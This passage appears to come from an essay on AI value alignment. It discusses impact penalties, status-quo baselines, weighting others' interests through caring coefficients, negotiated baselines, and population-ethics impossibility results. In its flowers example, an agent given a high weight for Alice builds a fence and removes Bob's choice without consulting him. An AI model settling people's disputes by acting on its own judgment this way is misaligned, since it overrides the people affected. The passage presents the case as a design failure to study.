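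The example is less damaging to a rule that the agent reapplies at every decision. Such a rule lets the town buy the ambulance, but forbids the ambulance from driving on toward a particular pedestrian whose prospects would be far better if it braked. The trip for milk never reaches such a moment, so the rule allows it. Requiring that nobody lose *in expectation, at each step* therefore seems the most practical way for a designer to avoid paralysis. This requirement works less well as the agent gets better at predicting who will lose, and it doesn't help Nadia, because everyone already knows that Carl will lose.

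MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response. The argument rests on weighing short-term benefits against long-term harms, so it loses its force against actions that aim to improve the long-term future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. But a person would then have to devote their whole life to that goal. For a powerful agent, this approach is close to the opposite of an impact penalty. The agent would steer the distant future according to someone's idea of what would be good, even though people disagree about that.

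### Weighing what people can do

Instead of giving everyone a veto, a designer can give everyone's interests some weight. *Be Considerate* measures these by how well other people will be able to pursue their own goals after the agent has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, present the same method as a way to respect a diversity of values. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives, apart from discounting, an extra reward of

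$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, V_i(s')$$

where $V_i(s')$ is the return that person $i$ can expect from then on, averaged over the agent's guesses about what that person wants. The weight $\alpha_i$ is called a caring coefficient.

*Be Considerate* compares several ways of combining these values in a grid where six agents, including the one being trained, enter at different points and want to play with a doll. When the trained agent maximises the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. When it looks after whoever is worst placed, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. A third rule, which has the same effect as Carl's veto, penalises the agent for making others worse off but gives no credit for making them better off. The agent then leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would lengthen the walk for one of the six.

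The rule about the worst-off need not favour the present arrangement. Suppose Nadia starts with a welfare of 2 and Carl with 10, and sharing the cuts would change these to 6 and 9. This rule recommends sharing because the lowest level of welfare would rise from 2 to 6. The veto rule, which depends on the largest loss, recommends against sharing because Carl would lose 1.

Any weighting has to put different people's gains on one scale. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that this is an old philosophical problem and that suitable weights may be hard to find. But the weights don't always have to be precise, because people who disagree about them can still agree on cases where one side has much more at stake. In one of the paper's experiments, two agents need the same key to finish their work. An agent that gives the other no weight leaves with the key. Returning it would lose the agent 1 unit and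 save the other 90, so the agent returns it once the other's weight exceeds about 0.011. Its behaviour then stays the same until the weight reaches 1, when it starts letting the other go first. In the grid example, an agent that adds up weighted gains will share the cuts unless Carl's weight is more than four times Nadia's.

High weights can also cause problems. In another example, Alice loses 20 units whenever someone walks through her flowers, which lie on the shortest path to an exit. With a weight of 0 for Alice, the agent tramples the flowers, and with a weight of 1 it walks around them. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 units on a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path. The agent has settled a dispute between Alice and Bob by taking away Bob's choice without consulting him.

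Alamdari and colleagues also suggest counting the tasks that people could still start. This requires knowing less about how much each person values each outcome, which helps when people disagree about values. But people's options also conflict, since one neighbour's drum practice can keep another from sleeping. Someone must also decide what counts as a single option, just as a designer who measures reachability must decide what counts as a single state.

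### Agreeing on the baseline

Another remedy still measures deviation from a baseline but lets the people affected choose that baseline. If Nadia and Carl agreed that equal cuts were the proper default, the present arrangement would count as the deviation, and the agent would be penalized for continuing it.

If Nadia and Carl choose before the grid is built, when each is equally likely to end up in either district, both have a reason to share the cuts, because sharing gives each of them an average of 1.5 units more than the unequal arrangement. Once they know where they live, Carl has a reason to refuse. This kind of procedure is therefore better for setting the rules of a new service than for correcting an old injustice.

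Chen's proposed insurance contract also sets the default in advance, but only the people who sign it have a say, and they often do not include those whom an agent might harm. An agent also earns no credit under this scheme for an action less risky than the default, so a bad default can persist even when a better one is available. Recent tests of office agents use the user's authorisation as the baseline, which is a simpler version of the same idea in which only one person has a say.

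A fair procedure also has to specify what happens if people fail to agree. If the old arrangement continues, those who benefit from it can hold out and regain their veto. A majority vote avoids this but may leave a minority badly off, and a neutral arbitrator needs some standard of fairness. People may find it easier to agree on such a standard than on the ideal reward, especially if they can revise the baseline later. The designer still can't avoid value judgments, since somebody has to choose who takes part and how their views count.

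### When no ranking satisfies every principle

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system that uses only people's rankings of the options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems may be able to escape this result, which depends partly on treating different people's preferences as incomparable. An agent that compares how strongly different people hold their preferences avoids that condition, but it needs a common scale to do so.

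Eckersley is more worried about results from population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with 1,000 people who each have a very high welfare of 100:

1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add a huge crowd of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone added has a life worth living and everyone else has gained, so this seems no worse.
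2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If the crowd is large enough, this greater equality seems at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.

Together, these steps imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than 1,000 people with excellent ones. Yet many people hold, as a fourth principle, that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of such lives. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. An agent that learns its reward from people's choices has the same difficulty, because those choices will reflect the conflict.

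Eckersley responds by letting the agent's objective leave some comparisons open, so that the agent can treat one outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Leaving just one comparison open isn't enough, because an agent that accepts the three steps above is already committed to an answer to the fourth comparison that the fourth principle forbids. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of this kind, the objective must leave at least two of the principles uncertain.

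A low-impact agent can still face such questions even if it never makes choices on this scale. Eckersley calls the opposing argument small-scale evasion. The stakes are lower for small decisions, but the same conflicts arise when a health service divides doctors' time between prolonging some lives and improving others, and a chain of small decisions can have large effects.

The agent still has to do something when its objective doesn't rank its options. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, and none of them is ideal. If the objective doesn't rank acting against doing nothing, it gives no reason to favour doing nothing. An impact penalty would still favour it every time, and so favour whoever benefits from the present arrangement. Searching for a better option would suit Nadia and Carl more, since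 the agent might find a cheap way to reduce peak demand and spare both districts. If it found none, it could ask the town to decide.
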